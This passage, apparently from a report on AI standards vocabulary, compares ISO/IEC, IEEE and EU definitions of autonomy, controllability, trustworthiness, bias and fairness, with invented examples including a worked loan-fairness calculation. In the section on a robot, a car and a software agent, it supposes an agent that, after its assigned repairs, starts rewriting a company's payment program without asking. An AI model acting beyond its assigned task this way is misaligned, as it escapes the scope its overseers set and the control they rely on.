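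Lawmakers have mostly kept the looser meaning. The EU's 2023 machinery regulation uses "autonomous mobile machinery" for machines whose essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction, so Freed's floor cleaner could qualify. Under *Advanced robotics*, a schedule to a set of British regulations, a robot can have autonomy even if someone also controls it by hand or remotely. The EU AI Act and the OECD both refer to "varying levels of autonomy".

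ISO's own committees use "autonomy" differently. Three years after ISO/IEC 22989 came out, a committee on earth-moving machinery finished a standard that defines "levels of automation and autonomy" for diggers and similar machines. ISO (2025) describes this standard as a taxonomy without requirements. Someone who buys a digger with AI software may therefore find two international standards that use the word in different ways.

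Some national bodies have complained about inconsistent terms within SC 42 too. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Canada National Body Contribution* (2024), Canada proposed a process for coordinating terminology across the subcommittee's projects and noted that Germany and France had raised the issue in April 2023. Canada warned of confusion where AI standards meet other fields, such as functional safety. Autonomy is a good example of the problem, though the paper does not single it out.

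Engineers could keep the word "autonomy" and still distinguish setting goals from working independently. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) considers a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without outside supervision and control. It distinguishes the *level* of autonomy from its *scope*. For example, a robot might plan its own path while a remote controller sets the overall goal.

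Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, calls a system automated if engineers know for sure what it will do in a given situation, and autonomous if they don't. This distinction is useful to safety engineers, who have to treat the two kinds of system differently. Oddly, though, it also means that a machine could stop being autonomous because someone studied it more closely.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) objects to defining autonomy by the absence of human oversight, and cites ISO/IEC 22989 as an example. It proposes one scale for how closely people supervise a system and another for what the system can do. The second scale runs from fixed, predictable programs to systems that modify or copy themselves. The separation makes sense because a company can change how it supervises a system without changing the system's code.

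The narrow definition causes few problems within SC 42's own documents. The levels of automation preserve the distinctions that other committees make with levels of autonomy, and a reader who knows the vocabulary can translate between them. Problems arise when a contract or a law combines documents from different committees, as in the hospital's case.

### Controllability of "automated" systems

SC 42's choice of the word "automated" carried over into a later technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). According to AI Standards Hub, the project dates from August 2021, when ISO/IEC 22989 was still a draft. The project's statement of purpose already cites the draft's table of automation levels, and its title included "automated" at an early stage, so the project adopted the new vocabulary before it was final.

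ISO/IEC 22989 defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in how it functions. The external agent can be a machine, such as a monitoring program that shuts down a faulty robot.

The statement of purpose for TS 8200 sets out what a designer has to consider. The main steps are easiest to follow with an invented case, a robot carrying a heavy load up a ramp in a warehouse:

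1. The operator must be able to observe the robot's state, including where it is, how fast it is moving and what it is carrying.
2. The designer must identify the states into which someone can switch it, such as paused, under manual control or off.
3. The designer must decide at which points a person can take over. The transfer should be easy and reasonably quick, with as little interruption as possible to both sides.
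4. Both sides can be uncertain during the transfer. The operator may think that the robot has stopped when it is still rolling.
5. Someone must test that all this works.

TS 8200 also has a clause on the side effects of changing a system's state. If the operator cut the power while the robot was on the ramp, it might roll backwards into somebody, so a safe "off" state for this robot has to include a brake.

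The purpose statement warns of bad consequences if a system can take wrong decisions "without any external intervention, control or oversight". ISO/IEC 22989 defines autonomy in nearly the same words. In SC 42's vocabulary, autonomy therefore resembles the danger that controllability is meant to prevent, and a specification on the "controllability of autonomous systems" would sound like a contradiction.

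A system might be both autonomous and controllable in the sense of TS 8200 if it could change its goal without permission but still had a stop button that worked. It would presumably also count as automated, since it functions without human intervention under some conditions, so the title of TS 8200 does not exclude it. A company that wanted to avoid the specification could try to argue that its product was autonomous and not automated, but it would have to say publicly that the product can change its own goals.

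### A robot, a car and a software agent

Three hypothetical systems show how differently the definitions work:

- The warehouse robot fetches shelves. A central program tells it which shelf to fetch, and it steers around obstacles using rules that engineers wrote.
- The self-driving car carries passengers in part of one city, with no driver. It learned much of its driving from data. Remote staff can help if it gets stuck.
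- The software agent, in 2026, receives an instruction to fix the faults in a company's booking program. It works alone for a day, divides the job into smaller tasks, writes and tests code, and keeps a log. An engineer can read the log and stop the agent at any time.

| Definition of autonomy | Warehouse robot | Self-driving car | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 8373: performs intended tasks by sensing, without human intervention | Yes | Mostly | Doubtful |
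| TR 29119-11: works for sustained periods without human intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TR 24028: follows its own rules as a result of self-learning | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| ISO/IEC 22989: can change its goal or domain of use without outside control | No | No | Doubtful |

The robot senses its surroundings and works through a shift without help, so it meets the definitions in ISO 8373 and the testing report, if a shift is long enough to count as "sustained". It doesn't meet the other two definitions, because engineers wrote its rules and a central program selects its tasks. It has full automation in the ISO/IEC 22989 table of levels.

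The car meets ISO 8373's definition except when the remote staff step in. TR 24028 is harder to apply because it is not obvious that the car's driving rules came from "self-learning". No engineer wrote them all out, but the company chose the training data and tested the result. The note in TR 24028 counts against the car in any case, because the remote staff are a form of external control. The car does not meet ISO/IEC 22989's definition, because the passenger chooses the destination and the company chooses the area. The car can pick a different route, but this changes only how it reaches the goal. SAE's scale would put it at level 4, high automation. In SC 42's table, it could have full automation if each ride is a complete mission, or high automation if the remote staff's help counts as intervention.

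It is doubtful whether the agent meets the definition in ISO 8373, which was written for machines with physical sensors. If reading an error message counts as sensing, the agent qualifies. Under TR 24028, the agent's training raises the same question as the car's, and the engineer's ability to stop the agent is again a form of external control.

The ISO/IEC 22989 definition is the most difficult to apply. An agent does not change its goal by dividing a job into smaller tasks or choosing a route. But suppose an engineer tells an agent to "fix the faults", and after finishing the repairs it starts to rewrite the company's payment program without asking. It may have changed its goal, or it may have kept the same goal and interpreted a vague instruction more broadly than the engineer meant. The log might not show which happened. The definition also depends on what the system is *capable* of,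 and a maker can't easily prove that an agent would never change its goal.

Recent work on software agents mostly avoids this difficulty by using looser definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses the OECD's current definition, the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance, and notes that even by this definition most agents are not fully autonomous. It also describes a scale adapted from SAE's, whose top level, "full autonomy", means performing all tasks without oversight or control. ISO/IEC 22989 would class a system at that level as fully automated unless it could also change its goals.

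The engineer's role also makes it unclear whether the agent is autonomous, because "without external oversight" can be read in two ways. It could mean that the agent can change its goal without anyone's approval, in which case an engineer who only reads the log afterwards makes no difference. It could also mean that nobody is overseeing the agent at all. The company could then make the agent heteronomous by assigning someone to watch it, even if that person never opened the log.

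## Trust and trustworthiness: meeting whose expectations?

ISO and IEC committees have defined autonomy in at least four ways, but since 2019 they have mostly kept to one definition of trustworthiness, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Three of their documents use it almost word for word. The committees may have found it easy to agree on because it doesn't specify who the stakeholders are, what they may expect or who verifies that their expectations are met.

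### Trust is confidence, trustworthiness is an ability

SC 42 defined both "trust" and "trustworthiness" in ISO/IEC TR 24028, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020). The report surveys what can go wrong with AI systems, from poisoned training data to faulty hardware, and what engineers can do about it. Its scope excludes levels of trustworthiness, so it has no scale like the IEEE's for transparency.

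The report defines trust as the degree to which a user or other stakeholder "has confidence that a product or system will behave as intended". The drafters took this definition from ISO/IEC 25010, a standard on software quality. Trust in this sense is a state of mind that need not involve liking or approval, as when a prisoner is sure that the lock on his cell will work as intended.

Trustworthiness belongs to the system, so a person can trust a system that isn't trustworthy or distrust one that is. The report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2022) adopted unchanged as an Indian standard, warns of both errors. People can come to rely on very reliable systems, such as those in aviation, in situations the systems cannot handle. People stop using unreliable ones, such as some electronic health records. Making a system more trustworthy can therefore create a new risk if people's trust grows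 faster than the system improves.

### One sentence in three documents

ISO/IEC 22989 adopted the definition of trustworthiness in July 2022 but did not define trust. That month, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (TS 5723, 2022) extended the definition to information technology in general.

| Document | Whose expectations | Characteristics given as examples |
|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 (May 2020) | "stakeholders' expectations" | 12, including safety, privacy and transparency |
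| ISO/IEC 22989 (July 2022) | "stakeholder expectations" | The same 12 |
| TS 5723 (July 2022) | "stakeholders' expectations" | The same 12, plus accuracy, controllability and robustness |

A source note in ISO/IEC 22989 lists the changes from the 2020 text, the missing possessive and a comma that became "and". TS 5723 made a more useful change by adding a note that verifiability includes measurability and being able to demonstrate something "by means of objective evidence". A marked-up draft from April 2022 has many corrections to grammar and cross-references, but none to the definition.

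The characteristics are only examples. According to the first note to the definition, which ones apply depends on the sector, product and technology. None of the three lists includes explainability or fairness, though ISO/IEC 22989 has sections on both in its clause on trustworthiness.

TR 24028 calls the sentence a "working definition" and gives no source for it. An advisory group of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, proposed the same wording in 2019, while SC 42 was preparing the report. The published texts do not show who wrote the definition first.

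### Why JTC 1 set up WG 13

JTC 1 covers all of information technology, including security, cloud computing and connected devices. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/WG 13 Business Plan 2021* (2021) says that trustworthiness was becoming an issue in more and more of these fields, and that several subcommittees were already writing standards on it. People in different fields could also understand the word differently.

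According to a history by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the advisory group AG 7 met online seven times between December 2018 and September 2019. It also held a two-day meeting in July 2019, which 17 people attended in person and seven online. The group compiled an inventory of work on trustworthiness and looked for common elements, which led to the definition. It then asked committees how far they dealt with trust and similar concepts, and began to turn the answers into a "heat map".

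The inventory and the map would soon be out of date unless someone maintained them, and AG 7 thought committees needed more guidance, so it recommended a permanent working group. JTC 1 created WG 13 at its plenary meeting in November 2019 and disbanded AG 7. The history does not mention any objections, but it is an official summary and might have left them out.

WG 13 writes definitions and models for use across information technology. It is not allowed to write standards for a particular field, which subcommittees such as SC 42 still write. The business plan says only that subcommittees "can use" WG 13's guidance, so WG 13 has to persuade them to use it. By October 2026, WG 13 had 124 members from 20 countries, as well as liaison representatives from other bodies, including the European Commission.

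### Inconsistent terms inside SC 42

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has had similar problems within its own programme. Its matrix of trustworthiness characteristics lists 42 terms against 20 published or planned documents. It shows that the committees agreed on the definition of trustworthiness but not on its parts.

In TR 24028, published in 2020, accountability means that people can trace an action to whoever or whatever performed it, so a good log is enough. In ISO/IEC 22989, it is the "state of being accountable", which a note explains as being accountable to someone, through particular means and according to particular criteria. If a bank's log shows which program refused a loan, the bank has accountability as TR 24028 defines it, even if nobody at the bank will answer the applicant's letters.

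Safety also has two meanings. TR 24028 defines it as freedom from intolerable risk, while the testing report from the same year defines it as an "expectation" that a system will not endanger people or property. TR 24028 even defines "value" twice, as a "unit of data" and as the beliefs and standards of an organisation. Its later clause on stakeholders extends values to individuals and groups, because the borrowed definition covered only organisations.

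ISO/IEC 22989 defines only five of the 12 characteristics it gives as examples of trustworthiness: accountability, availability, reliability, resilience and transparency. Safety, security and privacy are among the seven it leaves undefined. The matrix's row for human dignity is blank, but this is weak evidence that SC 42 ignored dignity, since the matrix was unfinished and some of the documents were at an early stage.

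Filip (2024) wrote in the *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* that SC 42's working group on trustworthiness was still developing the matrix. He listed coordinating concepts and terms as a key issue, and his examples included explainability, transparency and automation.

Standards committees may not be able to give each word a single meaning. TS 5723, for example, keeps two definitions of integrity. One is that nobody has altered the data without authorisation, and the other is that the data are accurate and complete. An address list full of typing errors meets the first definition, which security engineers need, as long as nobody has tampered with it. It doesn't meet the second, which people need when they use the list to post letters.

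### Whose expectations, and who checks them?

Suppose a supermarket installs cameras with software that alerts the guards to possible shoplifters. The manager wants fewer thefts, the guards want few false alarms, and shoppers don't want to be accused of stealing things they have paid for. Some shoppers have never noticed the cameras.

All of these people are stakeholders under TR 24028. Its definition, taken from a standard on the governance of information technology, covers anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or "perceive itself to be affected". The text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards explains that the drafters wanted to include people who do not know a system exists, and saw that a definition based on needs or expectations could leave them out.

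But trustworthiness depends on expectations. A shopper who doesn't know about the software expects nothing of it, so on a literal reading of the definition it cannot fail to meet her expectations. A more sensible reading would include her general expectations, such as not being searched without a good reason. Most people would probably accept that reading, though the definition does not require it.

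The definition also doesn't require expectations to be reasonable, so low expectations are easy to meet. If shoppers assume that such software often accuses the wrong person, software that often does so meets their expectations. TR 24028 advises makers to manage expectations by being clear about what a system can do, which inputs it handles reliably and how certain its outputs are. This is good advice, because overselling a system can get people hurt. Under the definition, however, a supplier could make a system more trustworthy by lowering what people expect of it, without changing the system itself.

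Expectations can also conflict. If the supermarket makes the software more sensitive, it will catch more thieves but also stop more innocent people. TR 24028 recognises that people may rank characteristics differently, and that some of these differences come from moral traditions such as Buddhism or Ubuntu. In the report, shared terms are meant to help people understand their differences and look for a resolution. The report also advises against calling AI trustworthy without specifying "who trusts whom" and in what respect.

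NIST, the US standards institute, takes a similar approach in its framework for managing AI risks. It notes that a developer may see the characteristics differently from the company that uses the system, and calls for balancing the trade-offs between them. For example, a highly secure but unfair system is undesirable. Neither document sets out how many false accusations are acceptable in return for catching one more thief. IEEE 7000 doesn't either, but it requires the people in charge to rank the values at stake and record the ranking.

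The word "verifiable" seems to make the definition stricter. In ISO/IEC 22989, verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils "specified requirements". According to a note, this "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification", so someone must first turn expectations into a specification. An expectation such as "treat me with respect" is harder to specify than "no more than one alert in twenty is false", which an engineer can test. If nobody tries to specify it, the software can pass every test without meeting it.

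TR 24028 concluded in 2020 that quantifiable measurements of quality that could help build trust in AI were "yet to be established". It also accepted that people without technical knowledge might trust a system because of an explanation of how it behaves rather than objective verification. That may be a realistic account of how people come to trust a system, but it doesn't establish whether they should.

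The definition also uses "verifiable" rather than "verified", so a system can meet it before anyone has checked the system. Nor does it specify who should check. SC 42 has avoided that question elsewhere. Filip reports that his group removed a phrase about self-assessment and outside audits "to build a trustworthy ecosystem" from the scope of a planned standard on AI that nudges people's behaviour. He attributes the removal to neutrality on conformity assessment, the principle that a standard should not favour checks by the maker, the customer or an outside body.

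### The European meaning: lawful, ethical and robust

The European Commission's expert group on AI set fixed requirements for trustworthy AI in its 2019 guidelines. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that such AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life. If the supermarket's software broke data protection law, it would not be trustworthy by this definition, even if the shoppers expected little of it. To reach the same conclusion under the ISO/IEC definition, a critic would have to argue that the regulator is a stakeholder who expects companies to obey the law.

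TR 24028 cites a December 2018 draft of these guidelines as an example of a proposal based on particular values, in this case those of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. An international committee would have had trouble adopting that basis, since most of its members come from countries where the charter has no force. The report does not give this as its reason for choosing a different definition.

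The European meaning sets a minimum that holds even when expectations are low, but it depends on the difficult word "ethical". The expert group tried to make it practical with a list of requirements and a self-assessment checklist for organisations, both voluntary. The AI Act's preamble refers to the guidelines and encourages companies to adopt further requirements inspired by them, but the binding obligations are in the Act's articles.

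### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers object that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Annette Baier explained the difference in 1986 with the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. On this view, trust depends on the other person's goodwill, and a machine has none. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* accordingly says the European guidelines make a "non-trivial assumption" that AI systems can be objects of trust.

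One reply is to define trust without goodwill. *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications* (2024) starts from a social science definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions because one expects that person to do something important. It argues that the definition can stay basically the same when the trusted party is a technical system. A passenger who sleeps in a self-driving car, for example, is vulnerable to what the car does.

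The ISO/IEC definition of trust requires even less, only confidence that the system will behave as intended. Baier would have called that reliance, so the objection applies more to the committee's choice of word than to its meaning in the standard. The objection is stronger against a passage in TR 24028 that describes trustworthiness in terms of ability, integrity and benevolence. The passage includes an AI system's "respect of sound moral and ethical principles" under integrity, which is a demanding requirement for a face-recognition program.

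The choice of word still matters if it draws attention away from the people responsible. When the supermarket's software wrongly flags a man, he needs to know whether he can trust the shop and its supplier. A note in all three documents applies trustworthiness to organisations as well as products, but labelling the product makes it easy to forget the company.

### Is it a marketing word?

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who served on the EU's expert group, argued in 2019 that only people can be trustworthy and that industry had invented "trustworthy AI" as a marketing story. Some evidence points to a commercial motive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, found several that stressed customers' trust. One held that AI could not fulfil its potential without people's trust, while another cautioned against trusting AI too much. TR 24028 also warns that a lack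 of trust could get in the way of AI's benefits, and WG 13's business plan refers repeatedly to market need.

This does not prove bad faith. Standards committees routinely justify projects by market need, and a company that wants customers to trust its product may decide to improve it. The charge is more serious if a company can call its product trustworthy without improving it, which the ISO/IEC definition allows if expectations are low or the company chooses which ones to specify.

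*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences. The review used TS 5723 as a reference for the characteristics of trustworthiness. Some scholars treat trustworthiness as an objective property of a system, and others as a person's perception of it. The review concludes that the research often favours technical precision over social and ethical questions, and that the concept is "shaped by those with the power to define it". Under the ISO/IEC definition, whoever lists the stakeholders and writes the specification has much of that power.

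*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) defends the term by arguing that trustworthy AI "is not a slogan" in the EU, because the AI Act, technical standards and market surveillance turn it into obligations that auditors can check. This is a good defence of the European system, but it relies mostly on the law, and the same word has no such support in a brochure outside the EU.

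The other reply is that a term that covers all of information technology has to be flexible. A hospital may care most about safety, and a bank about security and accountability, so each sector should specify its own characteristics. This flexibility has also helped the definition last. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) takes this context-dependent view from TS 5723 and applies it to language models and AI agents, which hardly existed as products when AG 7 chose the wording.

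This second reply works if a sector fills in the characteristics. "Trustworthiness" is then a convenient heading for a list of properties, each with its own definition and test. Without that list, a buyer who asks for a trustworthy system has specified very little. The supermarket would do better to ask for a maximum rate of false alerts and find out who measured the system's actual rate.

### Where the work stands in 2026

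WG 13's main project is now ISO/IEC 31303, an overview of trustworthiness and related concepts. In 2021, such an overview was only a preliminary item under another number. The German standards body dates the current project from 28 February 2024. The following month, WG 13 gave it priority and cancelled a planned reference architecture until the concepts were clearer.

The second committee draft of *Information technology — Trustworthiness — Overview and concepts* went out on 16 December 2025. By October 2026, the project had reached the enquiry ballot. If the draft passes, ISO and IEC could publish it in 2027. ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 remains in force, and ISO lists its periodic review as closed.

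Shortly before WG 13's meeting in September 2026, its convenor, Johann Amsenga, announced his resignation. ISO/IEC JTC 1 gives no reason and plans to call for a successor in spring 2027. The group decided to create two subgroups. One will consider whether people need guidelines for putting trustworthiness into practice, and the other will look for gaps in vocabulary between WG 13's projects.

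## Bias: from favouritism to systematic difference in treatment

SC 42 replaced its definition of bias within eighteen months. In May 2020, its report on trustworthiness, TR 24028, defined bias as "favouritism towards some things, people or groups over others". In November 2021, a second report, TR 24027, defined it as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. ISO/IEC 22989 adopted the new wording in July 2022.

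The new definition of bias covers any systematic difference in treatment, which, unlike favouritism, may not be a fault. It applies to a judge who gives lighter sentences to friends, but also to the widely accepted practice of giving longer sentences for murder than for theft.

### What the neutral wording gains and loses

ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), explains the choice. It accepts that bias has a "clear negative connotation" in social life, but argues that machine learning cannot work without systematic differences. A classification program that treated every subgroup equally would have to give everything the same label.

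The new wording also makes bias easier to measure. An engineer can count how often a system approves men and women, but would struggle to measure favouritism, because the word suggests a motive. Some voice assistants fail to understand people with speech impairments. This is a systematic difference in treatment, even though probably nobody meant to favour other customers.

The 2020 testing report, TR 29119-11, had tried another way of making bias measurable. It defined bias as the distance between a model's prediction and "a desired fair prediction", according to the matrix kept by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Someone has to decide what the fair prediction would be before this distance can be calculated. The matrix appears to mark both this definition and "favouritism" as early and now deprecated.

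Because the 2021 definition is neutral, the report can describe some bias as harmless or even good. A driverless car that mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants is biased, but the mistake does no harm if the car avoids both equally well. A hiring system might deliberately favour one gender to make up for past under-representation, and the report lists this as a positive effect.

The disadvantage of defining bias as systematic difference in treatment is that calling a system biased no longer criticises it. A supplier can truthfully answer that every classifier is biased. Critics have to call the bias "unwanted", which the report's introduction describes as "not intended in the objectives" of the system. Read literally, this description does not cover a program that rejects families with children because a landlord told it to, since the landlord intended the bias. The drafters surely did not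 mean to approve of the landlord, and they could still call the result unfair.

The published text gives the reasoning for the neutral definition, but not who proposed it or whether anyone defended the old one.

### Fairness without a definition

TR 24027 uses "bias" for the inputs and building blocks of a system, and "fairness" for its results and their effects on society. A university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications is biased but can be fair. One that rejects every candidate is unbiased, but qualified people would think it unfair. The two terms overlap somewhat, because a note to the definition of bias includes predictions and decisions, which are results, under "treatment".

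The report then leaves fairness undefined "because of its highly socially and ethically contextual nature". Views of fairness vary with culture, generation, political opinion and how the system is used. For example, using age to choose between job applicants may be unacceptable, but a doctor may need to consider it when choosing a treatment.

Two pages earlier, however, the same report roughly describes fairness: a decision or its result must respect "established facts, beliefs and norms" and must not come from favouritism or unjust discrimination. The word "favouritism" has moved from the definition of bias to the description of fairness. This description is not much help in a dispute. A bank that once required a husband's signature on his wife's loan was respecting the established norms of its time, and someone still has to judge whether that was unjust discrimination.

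### Two measures and one loan system

Clause 7 of TR 24027 covers several ways to measure fairness, including equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality. These measures can conflict. For example, a hypothetical bank might receive 100 loan applications from each of two groups, with 60 applicants in group A and 30 in group B who would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
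|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, approved | 54 | 27 |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, approved | 4 | 7 |
| Total approved | 58 | 34 |

*Equalized odds* requires the system to approve the same share of good payers in both groups, and the same share of defaulters. The bank meets this requirement because it approves 90 per cent of good payers and 10 per cent of defaulters in each group. *Demographic parity* requires the system to approve the same share of all applicants in both groups. The bank does not meet this requirement, because it approves 58 per cent of applicants in one group and 34 per cent in the other.

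A better algorithm would not remove the conflict. If *p* is the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of good payers approved and *f* the share of defaulters approved, then:

approval rate = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

When a lending system approves the same share *t* of good payers and the same share *f* of defaulters in both groups, the gap between the groups' approval rates is (*t* − *f*) × (*p*A − *p*B), where *p*A and *p*B are their repayment rates. Here that is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the groups repay equally often, or if the system is useless because it approves defaulters as readily as good payers.

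The bank could reach demographic parity by approving 58 people in group B as well. If it still approved 27 good payers, the other 31 would default, compared with four in group A. This would also satisfy equality of opportunity, which depends only on the share of good payers approved. But it would violate predictive equality, which compares the shares of defaulters approved, and it would leave 31 people with debts they could not pay.

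Among the people the original system approves, 93 per cent of those in group A repay, compared with 79 per cent in group B. Someone could argue from these figures that the bank is too lenient with group B, even though group B gets far fewer loans.

Supporters of equalized odds can point out that a reliable borrower has the same chance of getting a loan in either group. Supporters of demographic parity can ask why fewer people in group B would repay. If the reason is that employers have underpaid people in group B for decades, the system adds a second injustice by lending to fewer of them. The bank's data may also be wrong, since it has repayment records only for people it lent to.

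A committee can't settle this argument by choosing one measure for every AI system. If it required demographic parity between age groups, a program that recommends cataract surgery would have to recommend it as often to 20-year-olds as to 80-year-olds. If it required equalized odds, it would be endorsing whatever had made the groups different. These objections are weaker against choosing one measure for a narrower use, such as mortgages in a single country.

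TR 24027 recommends that organisations be "explicit and transparent" about their priorities and choose their measures accordingly. As a technical report, it could not require a particular measure. SC 42 followed it with TS 12791, a technical specification on treating unwanted bias. ISO/IEC (2024) describes its methods as "context-agnostic", which suits a committee that writes for all sectors. TR 24027 is still in use, and Singapore adopted it unchanged in 2026 (Singapore Standards, *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026*, 2026).

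### IEEE 7003: unjustified and inappropriate bias

The IEEE group on algorithmic bias initially defined bias in negative terms. Its February 2017 scope, reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, concerned "negative bias", which included the use of overly subjective data and of information that conflicts with discrimination law. It also included bias against groups the law does not protect, if the bias reduced people's well-being and there were "good reasons" to consider it inappropriate.

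A year later, the group's chair, its secretary and a member gave a more precise account. Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth (2018), in *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, distinguish two kinds of bias that the standard should help developers find, besides bias that is merely unintended:

- *Unjustified* bias is different treatment based on criteria "for which no operational justification is given".
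- *Inappropriate* bias is "legally or morally unacceptable" in the society where people use the system.

Suppose the bank uses postcodes because they help to predict repayment. That is an operational justification, so the bias is not unjustified, but it may still be inappropriate if the postcodes also closely track race. The test for unjustified bias is easy to apply and easy to pass, because the developer only has to give a justification. Whether a bias is inappropriate is a moral question, and the answer can vary from one country to another.

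IEEE rules let the IEEE P7003 Working Group publish its minutes, which give a view of the discussion that SC 42's documents do not. Its *Meeting Minutes* (2019) record a two-day meeting at which members considered whether to define bias by reference to the law. The objection was that legislation differs widely between countries and is "not necessarily our idea of ethical". Human rights were a possible alternative basis for the definition. Members also wanted wording that would let a user confirm that something "has or has not been achieved", without turning the standard into a box-ticking exercise.

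By November 2022, the IEEE P7003 Working Group had decided to leave bias undefined in the project's scope to "avoid constraining the use of the standard" (*Meeting Minutes*, 2022). The group left fairness to the main body of the text and noted that it could be a way of deciding whether a bias is a problem. SC 42 distinguishes the two words in a similar way. The minutes are rare direct evidence that a committee left a term undefined on purpose, though they concern only the scope and not the whole standard.

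#### Nearly eight years

In 2018, Koene and colleagues expected the IEEE P7003 standard to be published two and a half to three years after it was proposed. The IEEE P7003 Working Group's *Meeting Minutes* (2018) listed the last quarter of 2019 as the target. According to IEEE (2025), the board approved the standard on 11 December 2024, and it was published on 24 January 2025.

Disagreement over words caused some of the delay. The IEEE P7003 Working Group's *Meeting Minutes* (2021) mention "tension and misunderstanding" over the taxonomy, which arose because some members had been classifying types of bias while others wanted a structured glossary for the whole standard. The group decided to keep both, in separate sections.

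But a shortage of volunteers seems to have mattered at least as much. In 2018, the group had 78 participants, divided about equally between universities, industry and civil society. The minutes from that November include a question about whether anyone was working on the psychology section. In 2021, two meetings in a row had too few members to make decisions. In October 2022, members noticed that the draft did not yet deal with the rights of disabled people, and only 14 people attended the meeting the following month.

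#### Wanted and unwanted bias

The finished standard centres on a "bias profile", a record of how the developer has considered bias throughout the system's life. Developers must consider which biases they want, who the system affects, and how well the data represent those people. They also assess risks and evaluate the results.

In IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias*, members of the group explain why they did not try to eliminate bias. Christopher Clifton, the vice-chair, says a shop that offers credit cards wants its system to be biased against people who cannot pay, but not against men or women. Getting rid of all bias would be like flipping a coin. Ansgar Koene, the former chair, suggests checking whether a difference in outputs comes from a difference in inputs that is relevant to the task. If it does not, the difference in outputs is probably unwanted.

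The invented bank could pass this test because ability to repay is relevant to lending. The test would not help someone who thinks the bank should also consider why the two groups differ.

### Forty-two standards and no threshold

Besides interviewing committee experts, Mélanie Gornet examined fairness standards as a group in her 2025 thesis. She first identified three aspects of fairness in well-known ethics charters: avoiding bias, making systems accessible to everyone, and letting affected people take part in decisions.

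She then searched the AI Standards Hub, a British database of more than 400 AI standards. Of the 23 results under its label for bias and discrimination, 21 met her criteria. She added others from the database, the ISO and European committees' websites and her own knowledge, bringing the total to 42 documents, some still in development. She classified each by how central fairness was to it, which aspects of fairness it covered, and whether it gave information or told people what to do. The data run to March 2025.

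Almost half the documents came from ISO. Most mentioned fairness only in passing or as one item in a list of desirable properties. Bias was by far the most common aspect of fairness, and among the documents devoted to fairness, only one, a British standard on inclusive data, dealt mainly with accessibility. Nearly half the documents prescribed a course of action, which surprised Gornet, but they did so only in broad terms. A document might require developers to check their data for bias without specifying a method or an acceptable result.

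Gornet concludes that AI standards, which were supposed to make ethics charters practical, are no more technically precise than the charters. She found none that set a threshold for a fairness measure. In the bank's case, such a threshold might limit the difference in approval rates to ten percentage points.

The conclusion is convincing for the documents she read, but she could not read all 42. Where a text was unavailable, she relied on the publisher's description or a preview, which would tend to make the text look general. The unavailable texts included TS 12791, which might have been among the most specific. She considers IEEE 7003 the most comprehensive standard on fairness so far.

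### Why committees leave the number open

SC 42's stated reason is that fairness depends on context. Gornet adds a reason based on legitimacy: many people think lawmakers should decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, because the question concerns fundamental rights, in which standards bodies have little expertise. An open-ended text also makes it easier to reach agreement while the technology is changing, and saves the committee from making an arbitrary choice on a sensitive subject.

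She thinks they are right to avoid thresholds. A fixed number could encourage companies to do the minimum and stop, which she calls "extremely dangerous". But she warns that a vague standard can create a loophole if companies use it to show they comply with a law. A company could document its risks and carry out basic checks without preventing any harm.

A standard can address thresholds for bias without setting one number for everyone. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes a fairness standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre. The standard starts with a questionnaire on the risk of bias, then establishes thresholds for unfair bias that developers can use as benchmarks in testing. A buyer or regulator can then at least compare the test result with a threshold chosen beforehand.

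### The European draft on bias

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for requiring companies to avoid unfair bias without specifying how to measure fairness. JTC 21, the European committee, first adopted SC 42's two documents on bias, but *Standardised bias?* points out that neither is a full standard.

The committee is now writing its own standard, prEN 18283, to support Article 10 of the Act, on data. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), it covers bias testing, fairness measures and bias reduction, and a companion standard on datasets requires users to apply it too. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026.

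Its scope, as quoted in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The provider develops the system and the deployer uses it, so the bank's applicants are neither. If the bank's specification asked for equalized odds, the gap in approval rates would not count as unwanted by the provider or the deployer. The scope could be read more strictly, because it only "includes" such bias and adds the phrase "in the context of the AI Act".

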